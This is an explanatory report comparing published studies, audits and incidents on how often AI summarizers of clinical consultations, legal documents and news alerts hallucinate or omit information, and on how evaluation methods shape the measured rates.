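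| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 1,426 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The two percentages look similar because the omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultations, much of which doesn't belong in a note. The figures per note are less reassuring, with about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. Hallucinations were more likely to be serious, since 44% were major, compared with 17% of omissions.

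These rates are averages over 18 ways of prompting the model, and some prompts did much worse than others. The prompt that had the model extract facts first produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. A product with a well-tested prompt should do better than the average. But the doctors compared the notes with transcripts, so the study could not detect errors in transcribing the speech. Fox and colleagues also class the study as vendor-affiliated.

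Tests on audio have given worse results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province chose 20 approved suppliers of scribes. Supply Ontario, its procurement agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Among the 20 approved tools:

- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a finding of "no masses".
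- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one that the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These figures are for tools, each of which produced two notes. If nine tools had invented content in one or both of their notes, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained it. The vendors produced the notes without supervision and only had to declare that they hadn't edited them. The auditor general warned that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times, so the notes may have been better than a doctor would normally get.

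Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 available points (4%) in the decision, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A bidder needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor general's recommendation to increase accuracy's weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

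In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk replies that the tools dated from 2024 and that better ones have since replaced them. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as error rates for current scribes, but it doesn't excuse the procurement, since the evaluators had already noted these errors when the province approved the tools.

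Falk also argues, "Every serious deployment assumes clinician review of AI generated notes." Regulators assume this too. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and that this classification depends on the review. But Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

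Doctors' ratings of notes from their own visits are more favorable. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 doctors in California who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of them. The doctors reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that was misplaced or misattributed in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the notes got a perfect score.

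In 19 notes (5.3%), the doctors found an error that they thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note falsely recorded that a patient had diabetes. Another included an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor hadn't proposed. Taylor and colleagues emphasize that 94.7% of notes had no such error, but at the same rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes would have had one. This estimate is rough because the doctors had volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. They also relied on memory, so they could have missed errors that a comparison with the recording would have revealed.

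Doctors' additions to a draft can also show what the scribe left out. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from 248 visits in Melbourne with the final notes. Doctors made 872 additions, and the transcript already contained the information for 83% of them. Some of these additions may reflect personal preference more than a fault in the draft. But for the doctor's overall impression of the case, the share was over 95%, so the scribe had usually received this information and left it out. The authors' affiliations include the scribe's developer, which makes a finding unfavorable to its product more credible.

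### A census of three scribes

The study by Fox and colleagues is the most informative of these because it tested both the scribes and the method of counting their errors. The three scribes, which the researchers call A, B and C, wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations. The consultations were 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 American visits and 40 scenarios written by the researchers. The lead author works for Composo, a company that did not make any of the scribes.

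The researchers looked for errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to do so.
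3. When the two models disagreed, a third, GPT-5.4, decided.

Only 618 of the proposed errors survived review, about a tenth. Many were duplicates, and the researchers estimate that about 265 were distinct. The errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Graded against a written clinical standard, 77% of the 618 could plausibly have affected treatment or safety.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. This could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note gave the maximum dose of paracetamol as one tablet at a time instead of two.

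Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination. In one consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. In another, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two AI scribes recorded the thumb splint as part of the treatment. This error doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories, because the doctor did mention the splint and the scribes missed the correction.

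Scribe A dropped the diagnosis from some notes. For example, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the treatment advice without the diagnosis. Neither of the other scribes had a similar set of errors, so the format of A's notes may be the cause.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which made some errors more likely. When a name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A hospital's system would normally fill in the patient's name and sex. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

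Scribe A made errors in 21.3% of its notes, B in 40.4% and C in 42.3%. A received the transcript, while B and C processed the audio, so speech recognition errors may explain part of the difference. But A also wrote two notes for each consultation, and the products differ in other ways, so Fox and colleagues rightly decline to rank them.

They then tested how much the result depended on the reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, under a more lenient instruction. Claude now had to accept a possible error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

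| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted (%) | Notes with at least one (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8 | 54.8 |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 to settle disagreements | 10.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0 | 96.5 |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of notes flagged as having an error from 27.8% to 96.5%. GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction. Headlines about "one note in three" therefore depend heavily on the reviewer and the definition of an error.

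Two doctors also checked samples without seeing the models' verdicts. They upheld 32 of the 33 accepted errors they saw, which suggests that the strict method rarely counts something that isn't an error. But they also upheld all 13 of the rejected errors they saw. Those 13 came from a group that the models had rated as highly important, so they don't represent all the rejections. The doctors may also have been inclined to agree with any error they were shown. Still, the result suggests that doctors' own standard is closer to the lenient one.

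The strict figure is more useful for deciding how much to trust a scribe, because most of the errors it counts could affect a patient. It is probably too low for these notes, since it leaves out errors that the models failed to propose or wrongly rejected. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on which set of consultations the notes came from, so the overall rate depends on the mix and is not an estimate for ordinary clinics.

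### Why published rates run from about 1% to over 60%

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The paper attributes this range to differences in task difficulty and evaluation method. The studies described so far show how much the evaluation method can affect the measured rate.

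| Study | What the percentage counts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with a hallucination | 1.47 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with a hallucination, as reported by the doctor | 11.5 |
| Fox and colleagues, strict | Notes with any important error | 31.3 |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | Summaries with a hallucination | 42 |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | Summaries with any error | 67 |
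| Fox and colleagues, lenient | Notes with any error worth correcting | 96.5 |

Studies often differ most in the unit they use to report errors. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 35% of notes contained at least one, if errors were independent. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, includes one study with an average of 23.6 errors per case and another in which 4 of 11 notes contained something fictitious. Neither figure can be compared directly with a rate per sentence.

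Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues describe a study by one scribe vendor in which the share of notes flagged in the same set fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In another vendor's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, and clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%.

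The same problem affects claims about which errors are most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the published studies of AI-written notes that Fox and colleagues compare, but only 23% in their own study. The lower share is probably due to how the reviewers judged omissions, not to scribes that left out less. The strict reviewers accepted 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by finding that the transcript doesn't contain it, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The reviewers also excused an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, even in a section where a doctor wouldn't look for it.

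Studies that count the same thing can agree fairly well. Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18% of notes and Fox and colleagues in 15.4%, even though one relied on doctors' memories of their own visits and the other on AI reviewers.

The rest of the range reflects real differences between systems and tasks. GPT-4 produced far fewer inaccuracies than GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same notes, and a scribe working from poor audio has a harder task than a model given a clean transcript. But readers can't tell from published rates how large these differences are unless the studies used the same unit and the same standard. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs to test both on the same visits with the same reviewers.

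### Errors in clinicians' own notes

Clinicians' own notes contain errors too, and an AI-written note only has to be as good as the one it replaces. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared clinicians' notes with recordings of 49 visits at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs. Most notes left out some part of the visit. Only 31 accurately reflected the issues patients had raised, and only 32 included a medication list.

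Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people have, on average, at least one error and four omissions. They say their best prompts brought major errors below the human rate. With their eighth prompt, the 25 notes had 84 omissions, or about 3.4 each, slightly fewer than four. The estimate for human notes comes from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), which used the same collection of mock consultations. But different reviewers counted the errors, and Fox and colleagues have shown how much results can depend on the reviewers, so a fair comparison has to judge both kinds of note in the same way.

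Several studies have done so, though most asked for quality ratings instead of counting errors:

- Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, compared summaries of 100 hospital stays in New York. Trainee doctors had three minutes to edit each pair of summaries, one by a doctor and one by a model, before senior doctors compared them.
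- Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of Dutch summaries. The model was GPT-4o, and nobody edited its output.
- *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared notes that pass a patient from one medical team to another.
- *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient visits.
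- The Veterans Health Administration compared 11 scribes with 18 clinicians on recordings of five simulated visits, as UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports.

| Comparison | Accuracy of AI version | Completeness of AI version |
|---|---|---|
| New York hospital stays | Worse (more inventions) | Better |
| Dutch hospital stays | No significant difference | Worse |
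| Emergency handoff notes | Worse (4.52 vs. 4.90 out of 5) | Slightly worse (4.00 vs. 4.16) |
| Outpatient visits | Slightly worse (4.67 vs. 4.83) | Better (4.56 vs. 3.94) |
| Veterans' simulated visits | Worse | Much worse |

The AI version was not more accurate in any of these comparisons, but the differences were mostly small. The results for completeness were mixed. The New York result is worrying because the AI versions still contained more invented information after the trainees had edited them, although three minutes is very little time for editing. The Dutch summaries scored the same overall as the doctors' own, yet both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones. An average score can hide the few bad summaries that are most likely to harm a patient.

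The scribes did worst in the Veterans Health Administration's comparison. Blinded raters scored every note out of 50, and the clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. According to HealthDay (2026), the largest gap was for a visit about back pain, where the clinicians scored 43.8 and the scribes scored 20.3. Some of the recordings were difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks.

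This is strong evidence that the scribes tested wrote worse notes than attentive clinicians. But the clinicians in the study worked from a recording, while busy clinicians in practice have to look after the patient at the same time. The scale may also be unreliable. In an older study that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same emergency notes on the original version of the scale had a correlation of only 0.07, so a score could depend more on the rater than on the note. Averaging over many raters reduces this problem, and a gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance differences in scoring.

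According to Fox and colleagues, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study by a scribe vendor, found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes on the same visits. Doctors presumably don't often invent events at their own visits, so the 20% may partly reflect things they knew or did that weren't audible on the recording. If so, the true gap is wider than 11 percentage points.

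The objection therefore has some force for AI scribes, because doctors' notes are often incomplete and a scribe may sometimes leave out less. It is weaker for accuracy. It also applies poorly to summaries of existing records, because without one the doctor would often just read the record, or as much of it as time allows. Kahl and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors spend over five minutes per patient on this, and recommend an AI summary as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the record. A summary that omits a kidney transplant assessment may still be more useful than two minutes of skimming, but a doctor with time to read the notes would do better to read them.

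## Legal documents

A legal document often states a general rule and then narrows it with conditions, exceptions and definitions. Summaries often drop these qualifiers, and a client's position may depend on one of them.

Suppose a baker wants to leave her shop and asks an AI model to summarize this clause of her lease:

> The Tenant may end this lease on 30 June 2027 by giving the Landlord at least six months' written notice. The notice has no effect if any Rent is unpaid on the day the Tenant gives it. "Rent" includes the service charge.

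The model returns this:

> The tenant can end the lease on 30 June 2027 by giving six months' written notice.

The baker has paid her monthly rent, but she is withholding £400 of the service charge because the landlord hasn't repaired the roof. An adviser who read only the summary would tell her to send the notice now, but under the clause the notice is valid only if she pays the £400 first. If she sends it now and nobody spots the problem before the end of December, it will be too late to send a valid one, and the lease will continue.

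Even if the summary added "if the rent is up to date", the baker would wrongly think she met the condition, because in ordinary English she has paid her rent. Contracts give many common words a special meaning, and the definition may be dozens of pages away from the clause that uses the word.

Judgments are difficult to summarize for a different reason. They contain many statements the court doesn't endorse, because a judge may describe what each side argued, what a lower court decided and what would follow if a disputed point were true. "The landlord had no duty to repair the roof" is a serious setback for the tenant if the court held it, but not if the landlord argued it. A summary that drops "the landlord argued" presents the landlord's argument as the court's holding.

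### Lawyers and AI tools on the same tasks

The evidence on legal summaries is thinner than the clinical evidence. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that no public collection of legal summaries with human ratings existed, so the researchers built one from patents. The newest of the six models they used was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most other legal studies rank or score whole summaries and don't count the false statements in them.

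The Vals Legal AI Report, which the testing company Vals AI published in February 2025, compared four commercial tools with lawyers. Law firms supplied over 500 samples of typical work, covering seven tasks, along with model answers. According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers did not know they were in a study and received the work as ordinary client requests. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) explains that a program then scored all the answers, with their sources hidden, against the model answers.

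The table shows average scores for five of the tasks, mostly from Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025). Only one tool attempted the last task, research in a database of US company filings.

| Task | AI tools (%) | Lawyers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summarizing documents | 64.2 | 50.3 |
| Answering questions about documents | 80.2 | 70.1 |
| Extracting data | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| Writing chronologies | 76.3 | 80.2 |
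| Researching company filings | 55.2 | 70.1 |

Every tool that attempted summarization beat the lawyers, who scored 50.3%. The best tool, Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, scored 77.2%. But the lawyers' score is oddly low. They scored at least 70% on every other task in the table, and people who can find and extract information that well should also be able to summarize it.

The scoring probably explains much of this. A later edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR* suggests that lawyers lost points in both studies because their shorter, more direct answers may lack some elements of the firms' model answers. The lawyers in the later study also had fewer scores of zero than the AI tools, so they were more often at least partly right. A scoring method that rewards completeness tends to favor the longer summary, even if the shorter one has no mistakes.

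The report is therefore good evidence that the tools covered more of what the law firms wanted. That is an advantage, since a lawyer's summary can also omit the condition about unpaid rent. The report is much weaker evidence about faithfulness. A score of 77.2% does not mean that 22.8% of the statements were wrong or that 22.8% of the summaries contained an error. Refusals also lowered scores. LawNext reports that the tool Vincent AI lost points for declining to answer when it had too little data, although a lawyer would usually prefer a refusal to an invented answer.

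Elevate's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025), by a guest author, objects that the report gives too little detail about its methods to justify headlines that AI is better than lawyers, and adds that the report itself claimed to be only a "vibe check". Vals also lets vendors withdraw their products before publication, so the averages may leave out weaker tools. LexisNexis withdrew from the tasks in the table, saying an upgrade had made its results outdated.

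In the test most like summarizing a contract, the tools had to extract 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements. CoCounsel did much better than the other tools but scored only 61.7%. The later edition covers only legal research, so it doesn't show whether newer tools summarize better.

A year before the first Vals report, a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, had the opposite result. Amazon Web Services used Llama 2 70B to summarize public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. According to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model summarized only five submissions, and the prompt asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation.

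Riotact (2024) reports that reviewers who did not know AI was involved graded the human summaries about twice as highly as the AI summaries. ACS's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that the model did worse on every criterion and that ASIC concluded AI should "augment and not replace" human work. An official quoted in FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* described the problem as omission: "It wasn't misleading. It just really didn't capture what the submissions were saying."

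This trial is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and five documents are too few to support a general conclusion even about that model.

### AI summaries and official summaries of judgments

Some courts publish their own summaries of their decisions, which researchers can compare with a model's. In the U.S. Supreme Court, a lawyer employed by the Court writes a "syllabus" of each opinion and the Justices approve it. In *CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025), law students read opinions and ranked five summaries of each without knowing who or what had written them. The five were the syllabus, one each from the legal information services Westlaw and Oyez, and one each from GPT-4 Turbo and a small Mistral model that the researchers had trained on syllabuses. The students also counted the statements in each summary that were false according to the opinion.

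The students ranked the summaries on clarity, style, inclusion of relevant information and exclusion of irrelevant information. They often ranked GPT-4 Turbo's summaries above the official syllabuses, especially for clarity. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were less than half as long, averaging 321 words compared with 750 for the syllabuses, and the two were about equal on factual errors. The Mistral model did worse, with at least one error in about 20% of its summaries.

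The sample was small, with 57 readings of 33 cases, and both models date from 2023. The errors are more informative than the error rates because they show what a model can get wrong in a judgment.

| Model | Opinion | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | A prisoner testified that the police kept him incommunicado until five or seven days after his arrest. | The police kept him incommunicado for five or seven days after he signed a statement. |
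| Mistral | A lower court rejected every argument against a death sentence. | The lower court held that the Texas death penalty scheme was unconstitutional. |
| Mistral | *Sherbert v. Verner*, 374 U.S. 398 | *Sherbert v. Velelline*, 416 U.S. 456 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that a state had a valid interest in preserving the flag as a symbol. | The Court rejected the state's interest. |

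One sentence in the first summary mistakenly presents the prisoner's testimony as fact and moves his isolation from before he signed to after. Isolation could have pressured him into signing only if it came first, so the summary removes the fact that would help him.

GPT-4 Turbo's error is harder to notice because the state did lose. The Court found the law unconstitutional as applied to the person in the case, without deciding whether the state's interest was valid. A lawyer who relied on the summary might tell another court that that question was settled.

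The Mistral model scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on most automatic measures, which compare a summary's wording or meaning with that of the syllabus. It had learned to write like a syllabus, but it also made the most factual errors. A law firm choosing between the two by these scores would have picked the less accurate one.

Tests with somewhat newer models have given mixed results. *CourtPressGER* (Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues, 2025) compared press releases from Germany's highest courts with versions by GPT-4o and several open models. Three annotators, including a licensed lawyer, ranked the releases for 14 cases and consistently put the official ones first. GPT-4o came next, with an average rank of 2.7 out of 11 when given the full judgment, and the larger models' drafts seemed to need only minor edits.

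The official press releases would often fail a strict test of faithfulness, since they regularly include dates, case numbers and social context that the judgment doesn't contain. Court staff can add such details because they know the case. A model trained to imitate the releases could learn to invent similar details, as the early news summarizers did.

In *CJEUSumm*, Rataj, Steffes and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. They read some of the summaries and found no substantial problems with faithfulness, but they describe this check as anecdotal. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

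*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It compares human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The texts included EU laws, which have official summaries in 24 languages. Raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons with each model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence.

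These results combine the EU laws with novels, news and scientific papers. The laws made up 720 of the 1,820 texts that people rated, so the results for law alone could be different. The raters of the legal texts needed a university education and native-level command of the language, and their scores on a set of test examples had to roughly match those of an expert in EU law. They didn't have to be lawyers, so they could easily miss an omitted exception or a misused definition.

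People did better here and worse in the Vals report, which differences between the two studies may explain. The summaries of EU laws are official publications, while the lawyers in the Vals study were doing what they thought was routine work for a client. Vals also measured how well each summary matched a law firm's model answer, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for separate ratings of content and style.

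### Case files and depositions

A lawyer who takes over a case needs a summary of the whole file, which may contain dozens of documents. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on the files of 100 US civil-rights cases, most filed in 2025. The files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Legal experts had already written a summary of each case, which takes one to four hours.

An AI model looked in both summaries for 26 kinds of information, such as the parties, the filing date and the terms of any settlement. It then compared the details it found:

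precision = matching details ÷ all details in the model's summary

recall = matching details ÷ all details in the expert's summary

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. For 10 of the 12 models, precision was at least 10 points higher than recall. Dou and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly by omitting information rather than inventing it.

The test can't fully support that conclusion. A true detail that the expert left out lowers a model's precision as much as an invented one, so a precision of 66.6% doesn't show how many details were wrong. Elaraby and Litman's study of Canadian court cases is better evidence for the same conclusion, because their judge model counted omissions and misstatements separately and found far more omissions.

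Gemini reported simple facts well but settlements very badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.97 for the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for three kinds of information about settlements. These settlement scores are rough because only eight of the cases included settlement terms. A client who wants to know how a case ended needs this information, which usually appears only once or twice, near the end of a file, while the names of the parties appear throughout.

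Summary length accounts for some of the omissions. For the longest files, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800. A user could ask for a longer summary. Dou and colleagues also had models read each file in pieces of 16,000 tokens and update a checklist after each piece. Recall was 28.2 points higher on average than in the summaries by the five best commercial models. But errors that a model entered on the checklist tended to stay, so this method is better for finding information than for deciding what is true.

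Summarizing a deposition, in which a witness testifies under oath before a trial, can require connecting facts scattered over hundreds of pages of questions and answers. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that helps lawyers check AI summaries of depositions. They don't report an error rate, but they describe a summary that valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The transcript contained the figure but did not link it to life insurance.

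A search for "$10 million" would therefore seem to confirm the claim. The prototype detected that something was missing and labeled the citation "insufficient", but it also labeled it "accurate", so a lawyer in a hurry could still accept the claim.

### What invented citations prove

The best-known legal failures of AI involve court filings that cite nonexistent cases. In its later edition, Vals AI reports over 370 instances worldwide in which people used AI to prepare court submissions with invented citations, incorrect legal analysis or both.

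Most of the well-known cases arose when someone asked a model to find law or argue a point, not to summarize a judgment they had supplied. These cases show that models can invent convincing authorities and that some lawyers file them without checking, but not how often a model misdescribes a judgment it has been given. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) doesn't measure this either, because the legal research tools it tested had to find their own sources.

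Supplying the text does not always prevent invented law, though. The Mistral model produced *Sherbert v. Velelline* from an opinion that cited the real case correctly. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement* (2024) reports that some summaries of Indian and British judgments named US statutes that had nothing to do with the cases. This happened mostly with LegLED, a summarizer trained on text that included US statutes. These models are older or smaller, and the errors were easy to recognize.

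The number of known court cases is also a poor guide to how often summaries misdescribe real judgments. A misdescribed judgment is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read it and compare it with the claim instead of just checking that it exists. Even then, a court may not be able to tell whether the model was given the text, relied on its training data or had no part in the mistake. Many summaries also never reach a court, because lawyers use them to advise clients or prepare for meetings.

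The figure of 370 can't settle the question because it doesn't separate invented citations from incorrect analysis. But checking that every cited case exists, a common precaution, would miss errors like GPT-4 Turbo's in the flag case. A filing could give the correct case name and page reference and still attribute to the Court a decision it never made.

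## News

People who read a news summary usually have not read the article, and many never will. A doctor can check an AI-written note against their memory of the visit, but a reader can check a news summary only by reading the article it was meant to replace.

The best-known figure on AI and news, that 45% of answers have a significant problem, comes from a study of assistants that had to find their own articles, so it doesn't measure how well a model summarizes a supplied text. Apple's summaries of news alerts are much closer to that task, as are tests in which journalists gave chatbots the records of public meetings.

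### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for recent Apple devices, can combine several notifications into one short message on the lock screen. The notifications are already on the phone, so the model doesn't have to search for anything.

In December 2024, the BBC sent a 19-word alert that began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court". Mangione, who was accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was fighting extradition to New York. Some iPhone users saw a four-word AI summary instead: "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* shows both versions. The summary kept the name and the shooting but changed the victim to Mangione himself.

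The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more errors from a single day in January 2025. The BBC had reported that Littler won his semi-final at the world darts championship, but Apple's summary presented him as champion before he had played the final. Another summary read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the story was apparently about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player. The model may have supplied the name of a far more famous player, an error that learned patterns would favor.

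In November, a summary of *New York Times* alerts had announced "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Like the summary about Littler, this one presented a possible later event as if it had already happened.

News alerts are hard to shorten because journalists have already shortened them. An article on Mangione's court appearance would have made it clear many times that he was alive, but the model had only the alert's one sentence. Short inputs can't be the whole explanation, though. A quarter of the texts in Vectara's old test had 42 words or fewer, and the best models still had hallucination rates below 1%.

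Apple's model is also much smaller than the ones behind the main chatbots, with about 3 billion parameters according to AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). AI Forensics tested it on 900 ambiguous social scenarios. In 15% of them, the summary added an association that wasn't in the text, and 72% of these associations followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of the size added associations in only 6% of cases, so small size doesn't fully explain the errors either. The researchers chose ambiguous texts to expose this weakness, so the 15% isn't an error rate for ordinary alerts. But headlines are often ambiguous too, because they leave out words.

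AI Forensics also had the model summarize 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for White characters and over 80% of the time for Hispanic or Asian characters. Such differences can give readers a skewed picture even when every sentence in a summary is faithful to the source.

The false headlines don't show how often the summaries are wrong. People reported them because they were striking, and Apple has not said how many complaints it received. The Mangione and Littler summaries each covered two other stories, and the BBC judged those parts accurate.

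Apple at first declined to comment on the BBC's complaint. In January it replied that the summaries were optional and still in testing, and promised an update to show more clearly when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users". The objection is sound, since readers can't tell from a label whether a headline is true. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month, after another error involving *The Washington Post*.

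The summaries returned six months later in a test version of iOS 26, the next iPhone operating system. Miller's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a new setup screen where users choose whether to turn them on for news. A warning in red reads, "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." According to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*, Apple also concedes there that the feature "will occasionally make mistakes". The warning is honest, but a reader who followed it would have to read every original alert, so the summary would save no time.

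The newest change is in iOS 27, due in September 2026, which would summarize notifications with new on-device models, according to *Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (Lane, 2026). Lane calls the models "a real step up", but this is an impression, not a measurement, and Lane writes for Courier, a company in the notification business.

### Meeting records and research papers

Reporters often have to cover long public meetings they couldn't attend. For Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), the journalist Hilke Schellmann and a team of academics and reporters gave the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro.

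The team wrote three prompts for a summary of about 200 words and three for one of about 500. The simplest was "Give me a short summary of this document", while the most detailed listed six questions, such as who spoke and what the meeting approved. Each chatbot answered every prompt five times, for a total of 120 summaries per meeting. The team then compared them with summaries written by people.

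Every model except Gemini wrote better short summaries than the humans did, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt gave the most accurate results. Schellmann suggests this could be because the other prompts were more specific and set word limits. Asking who spoke and what the meeting approved can also lead the model to fill gaps in the record, though the team didn't test that explanation.

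The long summaries were much worse than the short ones. They included only about half the facts in the human versions and had more hallucinations, though their individual statements weren't necessarily less reliable, because a longer summary has more statements that can be wrong. The human summaries were also a demanding standard, since each took three to four hours to write, compared with about a minute for a chatbot. And a fact counted as missing even if the chatbot had included another instead that some readers would have found just as useful. But a reporter could still miss the story if the missing facts included an unexpected vote.

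ChatGPT-4o did best overall, with consistently less than 1% of its facts invented or wrong. That is an excellent rate, but it is per fact, so the share of summaries with an error was probably higher. Schellmann recommends that journalists verify even the short summaries and use the long ones only for background, never for publication.

All four companies had a chance to respond, but only Perplexity did. It wrote, "We don't claim to be 100% accurate", but said it was the only company "relentlessly focused" on accuracy.

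Science news requires more than condensing papers. The press team of the journal *Science* began testing ChatGPT Plus in 2023 and concluded that it could "transcribe" research but not "translate" it, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025). That is, it could restate a paper but not explain it to people outside the field. This complaint is partly about a task outside grounded summarization, because explaining a finding to outsiders usually takes background that the paper leaves out.

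Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) describes a workshop that opened with a list of current failures in journalism, including newsroom AI tools that invented quotes in summaries. The account gives no figures, but it suggests that Schellmann's advice to verify was still needed a year later.

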